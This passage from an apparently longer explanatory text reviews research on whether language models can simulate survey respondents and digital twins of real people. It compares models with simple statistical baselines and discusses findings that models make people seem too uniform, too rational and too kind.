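| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Pooled human answers, ignoring the promotion | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Human average for each promotion | 0.00 | 2.67 |

The rule that ignored the promotion came closer to the human distribution than any of the ten models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far away as the rule. The last row shows that averages can be misleading, since the rule with perfect averages did worse on the distribution than eight of the ten models. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B came closest of all the models to the human averages, but three others came closer to the human distribution.

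Moon and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were too uniform, which fits Qwen3-VL-8B better than the other two models in the table. The distance between two distributions can never be smaller than the difference between their averages. For Gemini and GPT-5.2 the two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that these models mainly misjudged how many packs people buy on average. This comparison is only rough. For two models outside the table, the distance is smaller than the error in the average, so the researchers must have grouped the answers differently when calculating the two columns.

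On the other two questions, the models predicted which brand people would choose much better than whether they would buy at all. Four models predicted a purchase under every promotion, and three others tended to predict more purchases under the promotions where people bought less. On brand choice, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, clearly beat all the simple rules. But the prompts contained much of the answer, because they stated each person's preferences, for example 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third.

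The pooled rule had two advantages over the models. It used human answers from the same experiment, which the models never saw, and it lost little accuracy by ignoring the promotions, because they barely changed what people bought. An experiment with stronger effects would be a fairer test of whether models respond to the conditions.

Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions worse, and prescribing a structure for the reasoning made them worse still. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits a model to one answer. Many shoppers choose noodles without any justification, which may be another reason why reasoned answers match theirs poorly.

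### Answers that fit together too well

Most research asks how people's answers to different questions are related, so predicting the correct distribution of answers to each question would not be enough. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce these relationships, using data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of real participants and had them fill in the questionnaire. A combined score from 0 to 1 measured how closely each simulated sample matched the human one, including the spread of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups.

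The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical method called a Gaussian copula, fitted only to other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The copula records how often people chose each answer and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related, then draws imaginary respondents at random. It contains no knowledge of work, change or people, so a language model that only equals it adds nothing beyond what a modest human sample could supply. But the copula needs that sample, so only the language model can be used for a questionnaire that nobody has filled in yet.

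The models got several things right, including the difference between managers and non-managers. When the researchers switched the job role in a person's profile from one to the other, the answers moved in the same direction as the real difference and by a similar amount, 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.46. But the simulated employees used too little of the answer scale. Within one person's questionnaire, answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for real people. A simple classifier could nearly always tell a simulated questionnaire from a real one.

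The errors would mislead a researcher who relied on the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven indirect effects, such as an attitude affecting performance through engagement, for which the human data showed no evidence. The simulated data showed significant evidence for four of them. A regression fitted to the simulated employees also predicted real employees' outcomes less accurately than guessing the average for everyone, while one fitted to real people explained 28% of the variance. A model that has learned that enthusiastic workers perform well may apply the rule to every enthusiastic worker, though many real people are exceptions.

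Newer models have not solved this problem. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, tested 47 text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one by a statistically significant margin in five of ten product lines, and significantly higher in none. Although SimBench found that larger models simulate people better, a new release won't necessarily do so. Companies mainly try to make their models better assistants, and SimBench's instruction-tuning results show that this can make them worse at representing disagreement.

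The follow-up also weakens one comparison in the original audit. The real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the models received scored 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the best model, but a second group of 100 real employees scored below the best models. With samples this small, the combined score cannot show whether a model is more or less realistic than people. The separate findings about spread and false relationships are better evidence.

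The follow-up also tested 14 models of a newer type that return a probability for every point on the answer scale, such as 40% for "agree" and 25% for "strongly agree". Averaged over all respondents, these probabilities came much closer to the human distribution for each question than single rounded answers did. But 33 of the 47 text-generating models did better than any of the new ones at reproducing how answers to different questions correlate. The new models give a separate set of probabilities for each question, and nothing ensures that the answers fit together as one person's would. They come close to distributional fidelity but fall short of Ramsey's standard, which concerns how traits go together in a person's life.

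### Knowledge of people or of published findings?

A sceptic can accept all the successful forecasts and still deny that the models have learned much about people, because their training text includes journal articles, textbooks and news reports about psychology. A model could predict an experiment's result because that text included the result itself or descriptions of a hundred similar experiments.

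Memorisation, the sceptic's first explanation, is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4's accuracy in the *Nature* study. If GPT-4 had relied on memorised results, it should have done worse on unpublished experiments, but in the working paper it did slightly better. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that unpublished ones are easier to predict. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried to get their models to recite the questionnaire. No model reproduced more than 4.7% of the questions, and how much a model recited was unrelated to how well it simulated the employees.

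An even stricter test uses new questions. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports a 2026 study in which GPT-4 predicted the average answers to new questionnaires months before anyone filled them in. The material included personality traits that GPT-4 had invented from the manual of a Bosch oven, so no psychologist can have published findings about them. Such averages are fairly easy to predict, since most people agree with flattering statements about themselves and reject unflattering ones. That tendency is still a fact about people, and GPT-4 applied it to cases that no article describes.

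The second explanation is harder to rule out, because an unpublished experiment can still resemble published ones. A new text about floods and carbon taxes is similar to many earlier texts about climate policy, and a model could forecast its effect from theirs. Human experts forecast in much the same way, and we still credit them with knowing something about people. If the published findings are true, learning them teaches a model about people. The difference between knowing the findings and knowing people matters where the findings are false or no longer apply.

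Many published findings are false or exaggerated. A large project retested 274 findings from 164 articles in the social and behavioural sciences and could replicate only about half, often with smaller effects than the original, according to DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026). These failures make it possible to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, because a model that had learned only what the articles claim would predict that every finding would replicate. AI models in the project could partly predict which ones would, so they must have learned something beyond the claims. That may have been something about research rather than about people, such as that surprising results from small samples often fail to replicate.

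Changing the conditions of an experiment is another way to separate them. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examines a common method that converts the description of a task into a list of numbers and fits a regression to predict people's responses from those numbers. In several behavioural studies, the method picked up accidental patterns, so its predictions failed under new conditions and sometimes reversed the true relationship. For example, if the serious illnesses in one study happen to have long descriptions, the regression may use length to predict how people judge an illness. In a new study with short descriptions of serious illnesses, its predictions would be reversed. Standard checks miss such errors because they test the regression on held-back data from the same study, which contains the same accidental pattern.

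This result concerns regressions fitted to a particular study's data, so it applies more to systems like Centaur than to a chatbot that gets no examples. But chatbots can get the direction wrong too, as three did when they predicted whether Koreans would buy noodles. A high correlation across a whole archive is weak evidence that a model gets such cases right. If 65 of 70 experiments turn out as most people would expect, a model that always predicts the expected result will look excellent despite being wrong about the other five, which are the ones a researcher would most want to know about in advance. The most informative test would therefore measure a model's accuracy only on experiments that were run after its training data ends and in which a well-known effect disappears or reverses.

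Such tests may become harder to run. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which researchers publish results from simulated participants and later simulations build on those results. Published findings would then partly describe earlier models, so a new model could match them more closely while predicting people less accurately.

One safeguard is to keep surveying some real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint, concludes that simulated participants are unreliable as substitutes and studies how to use model predictions alongside human data. In a simple version, suppose a model's simulated population rates a carbon tax 58 on average. Researchers ask 200 real people, whose ratings average 49, while the model's predictions for the same 200 average 57. The model was 8 points too high for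 these people, so the corrected estimate for the population is 50.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If predictions and answers correlate at *r*, and the researchers weight the predictions optimally, then *n* real people are as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) people would be without predictions. The 200 people would be as informative as 267 if the correlation were 0.5, but only as informative as 220 if it were 0.3.

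## Predicting a particular person

How accurately a model predicts a person's answers depends partly on what it knows about them. Developers have tried to improve accuracy by building digital twins, language models that receive a detailed record of one real person, such as an interview or hundreds of survey answers, and answer questions as that person would. These records describe a person well in general but help much less with questions on topics they don't cover.

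### What "85% accurate" measures

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the idea famous by simulating 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The researchers put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into a prompt that told a language model to imitate that person. They then asked the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the first version of the study, the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

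The figure is a ratio:

relative accuracy = how often the agent matches the person ÷ how often the person matches their own earlier answer

Dividing by people's own consistency accounts for changes in their answers. But an agent can also raise its ratio with answers that anyone could guess without an interview. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A program that answers "agree" for everyone would have a relative accuracy of 0.80/0.90, or 89%, without using information about any individual.

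Park and colleagues later ran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and compared them with such a program. The last column of the table shows each method's result on a scale where 0% is the program's score and 100% is people's own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
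| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer achieves a relative accuracy of 75%, and an agent with only a person's demographics does barely better. With the interview, the agent reaches 87%, about half of the way from 75% to 100%. With survey answers as well, it reaches 92%, about two-thirds of the way. The agents therefore learn about individuals from these records, but much less than a reader might infer from 87% or 92% alone.

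The score can exceed 100%. A person's two answers both contain noise, so an agent that knew the person's settled opinion would match either answer more often than the two answers match each other.

Correlations can also overstate an agent's accuracy. Agents given only demographics estimated people's scores on five personality traits with a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as the error from giving everyone the sample's average for each trait. As with the gamble and trust ratings of Maria, Tom and Aisha, differences between the traits' averages probably raised the correlation. Agents given both the interview and the survey had an average error of 0.47, so the richer records clearly helped here. When participants retook the test, their own scores differed by an average of 0.30.

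The interview and survey did not help predict choices in five economic games, in which participants decided how much to share with, trust or cooperate with others for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own earlier choices gave 0.21. Hearing participants talk about their lives and opinions apparently reveals little about how they split money with a stranger.

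### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, since published in *Science Advances*. They recruited 1,784 Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They created a twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's full set of answers. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

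The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between twin and person by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one of six possible points and the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
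|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 the twins still accounted for only about 4% of the variance between people. A model with no personal information had a correlation of 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question.

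Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full records might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is still one point off, but the twins with the full records put the two people in the right order. The right order is enough for a charity deciding whom to call first, but not for software that has to answer in someone's place.

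The twins were also too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 on a 0-to-1 scale) than to its own human's answer (0.252). Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

Park and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated this comparison. Their best agents matched the person's answer 73% of the time and a generic agent's answer 64% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Peng and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference. But the answers Park and colleagues predicted were also closer to what the agents had been told. Even after removing survey questions that overlapped with the interview, they estimate that the interviews contain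 the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. On the economic games, where the records were less relevant, the newer model did no better than the average. This suggests that relevance matters more than the model, although settling the question would require running Opus 5.5 on the 19 studies.

### Taking one answer apart

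A low correlation could mean that people are fickle. If Maria's answer depends mostly on her mood, no twin could predict it. Ahn and colleagues tested this with data from 2,058 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. These people belonged to the pool from which Peng and colleagues recruited. Ahn and colleagues analyzed 49 questions and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

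The method is easiest to follow with a single answer. Suppose Maria rates her support for a tax on sugary drinks at 90.

1. Subtract the item mean. If people on average answer 50, Maria's deviation is +40.
2. Separate the stable part of the deviation from noise. If Maria could answer the question many times without remembering her earlier answers, she might average 76. Her stable deviation is then +26. The other +14 is noise, perhaps because she has just read an article about diabetes.
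3. Split the stable part in two. Maria may tend to choose high numbers, so that her stable deviation averages +7 over all the questions. This is her person signal. The remaining +19 is specific to Maria and sugar taxes, and Ahn and colleagues call it the person-by-item signal.

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

90 = 50 + 7 + 19 + 14

As with Tom's risk test, separating the stable part from noise requires at least two answers from each person. The correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance, which was 0.612. A statistical model then divided that share between the two signals. Maria's numbers are typical, since the standard deviations of the two signals and the noise are about 7, 19 and 16 points.

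| Part of the deviation | Maria | Share of variance | Recovered by the language model | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | +7 | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | +19 | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | +14 | 38.8% | – | – |

The last two columns show how much of each signal's variance GPT-4.1-mini's answers could predict, and how much the person's own answers from four weeks earlier could predict. The model never saw those earlier answers, which predict less than 100% only because they contain noise.

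People are therefore fairly predictable, and the model misses most of what is predictable about them. It fails most on the largest part, which is how a person's view of a specific question differs from their general tendency. Someone who knows nothing about Maria would typically misjudge that part by 19 points. The best possible use of the model's answers would reduce the error to about 18 points, and using her earlier answer would reduce it to 12.5.

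As a result, the item mean is hard to beat. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the item mean for everyone was more accurate than using language models on all four datasets they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On one dataset, the twins' relative accuracy was 89%, compared with 93% for the item mean. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the item mean, like the copula fitted to Lithuanian employees' answers, requires human answers to the same question.

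Richer personas improved predictions, but accuracy remained low. In the 19 new studies, Ahn and colleagues found that predictions explained 0.10% of the variance in people's deviations with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. The improvement was real, because giving each person another participant's predictions reduced the figure to almost nothing. But if answers in these studies were as stable as in the repeated survey, a perfect predictor would have explained about 61%.

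Fine-tuning on human answers made the variation among the twins' answers more realistic, but it did not make the twins better at predicting individuals. The spread of answers from fine-tuned GPT-4.1 rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the amount of person-by-item signal it recovered fell by more than half. Its answers resembled the shuffled predictions for Maria, Tom and Aisha, which had a realistic spread but were matched to the wrong people. The Socrates models, trained on 170 social science experiments, had a related problem. One version explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%.

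### Personas without the person's own opinion

Most simulated respondents are built from much less information than these twins. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographics of real people from the U.S. General Social Survey and the World Values Survey and had them answer as those people. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common real answer among people with the same demographics. On the U.S. survey, no model did better than the table. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

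The table had an advantage because it contained real answers to the same questions. But the models were supposed to supply that knowledge of what people with a given background think. Larger models did not do this more reliably, and giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied how people change their minds. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, played each participant, using a persona based on the participant's demographics, personality and familiarity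 with the topic.

When the prompt included the person's real first opinion, five of the six models predicted the second one without leaning systematically to either side. Their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 steps. When the models had to guess the first opinion from the persona, all six got the distribution of first opinions wrong and then got the second opinions wrong too. In further tests on three models, leaving demographics and personality out of the prompt had no consistent effect.

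The real first opinion helped so much partly because people often kept it, so even copying it would have been a decent forecast. The models' opinions changed more often than people's did, though in smaller steps. *HouseholdBench* similarly found that models underestimated how persistent people's beliefs are.

The models' rankings of which comments each participant would find most convincing were also almost unrelated to the participants' own rankings. Participants disagreed so much that there was hardly a common ranking to learn, yet the models kept favouring the same comments whichever person they were playing. How convincing someone finds a comment seems to depend mostly on how that particular person responds to that particular comment, and on noise, but the models responded as if it depended mostly on the comment itself.

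### Missing information or unused information

Twins may predict individuals poorly because their records lack the necessary information and new questions are needed to collect it. The records may also contain the information but the models fail to use it, a problem that calls for better models.

Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression on the records. This is a linear method that keeps its coefficients small so that no single variable counts for too much. It explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations on the repeated survey, compared with 5.28% for the language model. On the 19 new studies, the figures were 9.00% and 4.44%. The records therefore contain information that the language models missed.

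But the regression's 15.35% is still only a quarter of the stable 61.2%. The language model fell short of the stable share by about 56 percentage points, and the regression shows that at least 10 of these were available in the records. The other 46 may be missing from the records, or present in a form that a linear method cannot detect.

The regression also had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question which parts of the records were relevant, while the language model had to guess. Suppose people who save a lot of money tend to oppose sugar taxes. Maria's record might state how much she saves, but a model that has never learned this connection can't use her savings to predict her view. It then lacks information about people in general rather than about Maria.

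Park and colleagues' results suggest that the information a model fails to use matters more when the records are close to the questions. They gave the same interviews and survey answers to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, before and after training it on other participants' answers to the target questions. The share of answers it matched rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, although it received no new information about the people it was imitating. This closed more than half of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers. The model matched only 62.2% when it was trained on demographics and answers without the interviews and surveys.

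By contrast, the study of belief change probably lacked the information a model would need. Pohl and colleagues found that demographics and personality had little connection with how people's opinions changed, so no model, however capable, could have used them to predict the changes well.

The best evidence that relevance matters comes from comparing different questions put to the same twins. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to these were almost as stable. The records included party and political ideology, which are good clues to whether someone supports a policy. Maria's opinion of a sugar tax is therefore one of the easier things to predict about her.

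Peng and colleagues, however, found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. Their studies asked about less familiar matters, such as what people think of donors who give to both parties, and knowing a person's own party helps less with these. Twins also did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and better on those about personality and social relations.

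Some traits are easier to predict because people reveal them when they talk. In a Russian study of 645 people described in CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026), five models read interviews and predicted each person's answers to psychological tests. The models did best on religiosity and extraversion and had more difficulty with hidden anxiety and ideas about fairness. For some traits, a shorter and more relevant excerpt worked better than a longer one. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, their predictions still matched 67.1% of answers, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript.

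When a model uses a general record of a person to predict an unrelated answer, the main obstacle is probably missing information. Adding more of the same kind of record is therefore unlikely to help much. A few questions closely related to the answer being predicted should help more, as in *VISTA*, where eight well-chosen questions provided most of the benefit of a full questionnaire.

### When groups are enough

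Defenders of simulated respondents can reply that many uses, like the shop's choice between two slogans, need only averages, so errors about individuals don't matter if they cancel out. Ahn and colleagues accept this, and argue that a study needs to show only as much fidelity as its purpose requires.

The reply is right in principle, but the errors often don't cancel. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the human average roughly as well. Simulating another thousand twins would not help, because they would share the same error.

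A model can misstate the differences between groups even when it gets the averages right. Chen and colleagues found that a person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This can happen even if each individual prediction is sensible. Suppose 55% of one party's supporters trust banks and 45% of the other's do. A model that gives every persona its most likely answer will predict that everyone in the first party trusts banks and nobody in the second does.

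Such exaggeration would mislead a company that uses simulated customers to decide which group to target, even though the company needs no information about individuals. Chen and colleagues also tested this use and found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and chose the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

Agents exaggerate less when they have richer records of people. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, compared with 0.57 for agents given only demographics and 0.38 for agents given the interview and survey. The better-informed agents also overestimated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the demographic agents. The case for using well-informed agents is therefore stronger than the case for demographic personas, even when the goal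 isn't to predict individuals.

The records may also make the agents fairer to different groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. When Park and colleagues' agents had only demographics, their accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points by education and 3.7 by income. With the interview and survey, these gaps shrank to 2.7 and 2.6 points, no larger than the gaps in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers.

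However, someone has to collect those records first. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A researcher with a single question would do better to ask the thousand people directly. Interview agents make more sense if researchers will reuse them for many questions on related subjects.

Other proposed uses do require accurate predictions about each individual. Peng and colleagues mention AI agents that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. An agent that relied on the average answer to each question would seek the same salary and the same kind of partner for everyone. But a personal agent can ask the person what they want, which makers of simulated respondents are trying to avoid having to do.

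## Whether models expect people to be too rational and too kind

Researchers have found signs that when models simulate people, they tend to expect them to be more rational and kinder than real people are. Both errors could come from the training text, which contains more of what people say about behaviour than of behaviour itself. They could also come from the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

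### What people do and what they say about it

Imagine Tom joins a gym. He tells an online forum that he goes three times a week, and his sister explains on her blog that he goes to lose weight. The gym's entry log shows that he goes about once a week, nearly always on days when he works nearby. The forum post and the blog can end up in a model's training text, but the log almost certainly won't.

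The sister's explanation is folk psychology, the everyday beliefs people hold about why others act as they do. These beliefs are often right, but people using them tend to credit others with reasons where habit or convenience would explain more. Novels and news stories have the same bias, since a character who acts for no reason makes a poor story. A model that learned mostly from such text might predict that people do what they intend and have good reasons for it.

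The training text also contains much evidence against this view. Psychologists have written thousands of papers about people's systematic errors, and forum users admit to paying for gym memberships they never use. A model can therefore learn both the folk account and the corrections to it, and only experiments can show which shapes its predictions.

### Predicting gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran the first clear test in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, first released in 2024. They took 9,831 problems from a large collection of people's choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers described the same gambles to five post-trained models, now several generations old, and asked which gamble a participant would choose. The results were similar when they asked what share of participants would choose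 each gamble, or told the model to choose for itself.

The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's real choices and with the choices of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | With people's choices | With the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
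| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

Every model's predictions were closer to the imaginary agent's choices than to people's. The study's error figures imply that GPT-4o expected people to prefer the option with the higher average payoff in about 97% of the problems, while people preferred it in about 74%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

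Reasoning raised Llama 3 70B's correlation with people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it also raised the model's average squared error from 0.11 to 0.16. The coin flip shows how reasoning can raise the error. Only 35 of every 100 people take the flip, although it pays more on average than the sure $50. A model whose reasoning led to the flip every time would predict that all 100 take it, for a squared error of 0.65², or 0.42. A model that guessed 50 would have an error of only 0.02.

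Without reasoning, the predictions were noisier. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were best explained by a mixture in which it sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them. If it ignored them, it would treat a 10% chance of $100 the same as a 50% chance, and predict that people would prefer that gamble to a sure $20.

In this test, "rational" means only choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Someone who takes the sure $50 because her rent is due isn't making a mistake, and economists' standard theory of rational choice allows for such caution. People also buy lottery tickets and insurance, although both usually lose them money on average. The experiment shows that the models predicted people would choose almost entirely by average payoff, but not that the models overestimated how well people reason in general.

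### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite task, inferring people's preferences from their choices. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and his colleagues, participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets. They ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. The models received the same choices in pairs and picked the one in each pair that was stronger evidence of that preference.

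Psychologists model such inferences by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most:

probability of choosing an option = *e*^*U* / (sum of *e*^*U* over all the options)

Here *U* is the total value of the sweets in an option. Suppose a red sweet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to someone, and every other sweet is worth 1. If she picks the red sweet over a green one, the chance that it is worth 3 to her rises from 50% to 64%. If she gives up both a green and a yellow sweet to get it, the chance rises to 73% instead, so this choice is stronger evidence that she likes red.

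People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with calculations of this type. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings correlated at 0.95 with the calculations and 0.97 with people's rankings. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings matched the calculations a little less closely. GPT-4o's rankings then correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the calculations (0.74 at best), so it agreed with people even where they differed from the calculations.

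The models therefore misjudged how people behave but agreed with people about how to interpret behaviour. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains why chatbots can seem so human. Readers who expect others to be rational will find a rational imitation convincing, whether or not people actually behave that way.

This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks are less closely related than it suggests. The formula for the sweets works for any tastes, including a taste for safety, so a model that follows it need not expect people to maximise average payoffs. Liu and colleagues also note that they did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles. They cite a 2006 study in which people underestimated both how cautious and how reckless others were. People therefore err in the same direction as the models, but nobody has compared the size of the two errors on the same problems.

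### How newer models choose

Later studies have mostly measured models' own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five models with 360 people. In one game, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin. When the odds were only 6 to 4, people bet about a quarter of what they had, and they bet more as the odds improved. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds. In a card game whose payoffs the players had to discover, all five models beat the human participants.

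*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. Prompts about emotions moved their choices in the same direction as people's. But in one example from the paper, a model that was asked to think about fear worked out that it should gamble, then declined because the user wanted it to show fear, whereas a frightened person doesn't usually work out the best bet first.

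Newer models, however, are more rational in some tasks than in others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments economists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. So a model might avoid losses as people do, yet correctly judge that a run of heads doesn't change the odds of the next coin toss. The literature review in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also reports that models respond more strongly than people to nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice.

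These studies show that the assistant character is a poor stand-in for a human gambler, so a researcher who has it play a participant will probably get choices that are too consistent. They don't establish what the same models expect of other people. A model could choose consistently and still predict people's mistakes, just as a chess champion can avoid blunders and still know which ones beginners make.

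### Overrating kindness and honesty

Models themselves are also unusually cooperative. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), groups of models were more inclined to cooperate than groups of people and differed less from one another. Simulated customers were also too polite and too patient. But as with gambling, a cooperative model could still accurately predict how cooperative people are.

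Researchers from St Petersburg tested this view directly in the Russian study of 645 interviewees, comparing the models' predictions with people's own answers on 38 measures. According to CNews, the models tended to rate people as kinder and more honest than their own answers indicated. The models underrated narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and how much people care about possessions. The researchers call this an idealisation effect. The CNews article is based on information from the university and does not give the size of the effect.

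Caution alone cannot explain why models' predictions make people look better on average than they are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of personality often stay close to a generic expectation of how people score, whoever the person is. Suppose three people score 20, 40 and 60 for narcissism, and a model moves each of them halfway towards the true average of 40. It predicts 30, 40 and 50, which is wrong for two of them but right on average. If it moves them halfway towards 30 instead, it predicts 25, 35 and 45, and underrates the group's narcissism by an average of 5 points. So when predictions are too flattering on average, either the generic expectation is too kind or the interviews make people look too good.

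Interviews may well give a model too kind a picture of people, even if it interprets the interviews correctly, because people often show an interviewer their best side and admit more in a questionnaire. But questionnaires are self-descriptions too, and people may overstate their honesty in them. If they do, the models overrate people's actual honesty by even more than the study found.

### What post-training does to predictions

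Liu and colleagues tested five models that had all been through post-training, so their results cannot show whether the rational bias came from the text or from the post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* by comparing base models with the assistants developers made from them.

They used Psych-201, the successor to the collection of transcripts that Centaur learned from. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including experiments with children and studies that compare cultures. In one experiment, participants saw a series of letter strings and pressed one key for English words and another for non-words. The participant in the paper's sample transcript accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane", a real word, and a model has to expect mistakes like this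 to predict people well.

The researchers measured this by negative log-likelihood, which is the −ln *p* penalty from pretraining applied to the participant's actual responses. Take a participant who recognises nine out of ten real words. A model that gives "word" a probability of 0.90 every time has an average penalty of 0.33:

(9 × −ln 0.90 + −ln 0.10) / 10 ≈ 0.33

A model that gives "word" a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 0.47. It is better at recognising words but predicts this person less accurately, because the one slip adds a large penalty.

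Binz and colleagues report the differences between models as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They calculated *d* for each experiment and averaged the results. The first three rows of the table cover three model families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), and the next four cover successive generations of one family.

| Change to the model or prompt | Effect on the prediction of people |
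|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | 0.11 worse |
| Training to reason | 0.14 worse |
| Training to process images | 0.07 worse |
| Instruction training, Qwen2 | 0.02 worse |
| Instruction training, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 worse |
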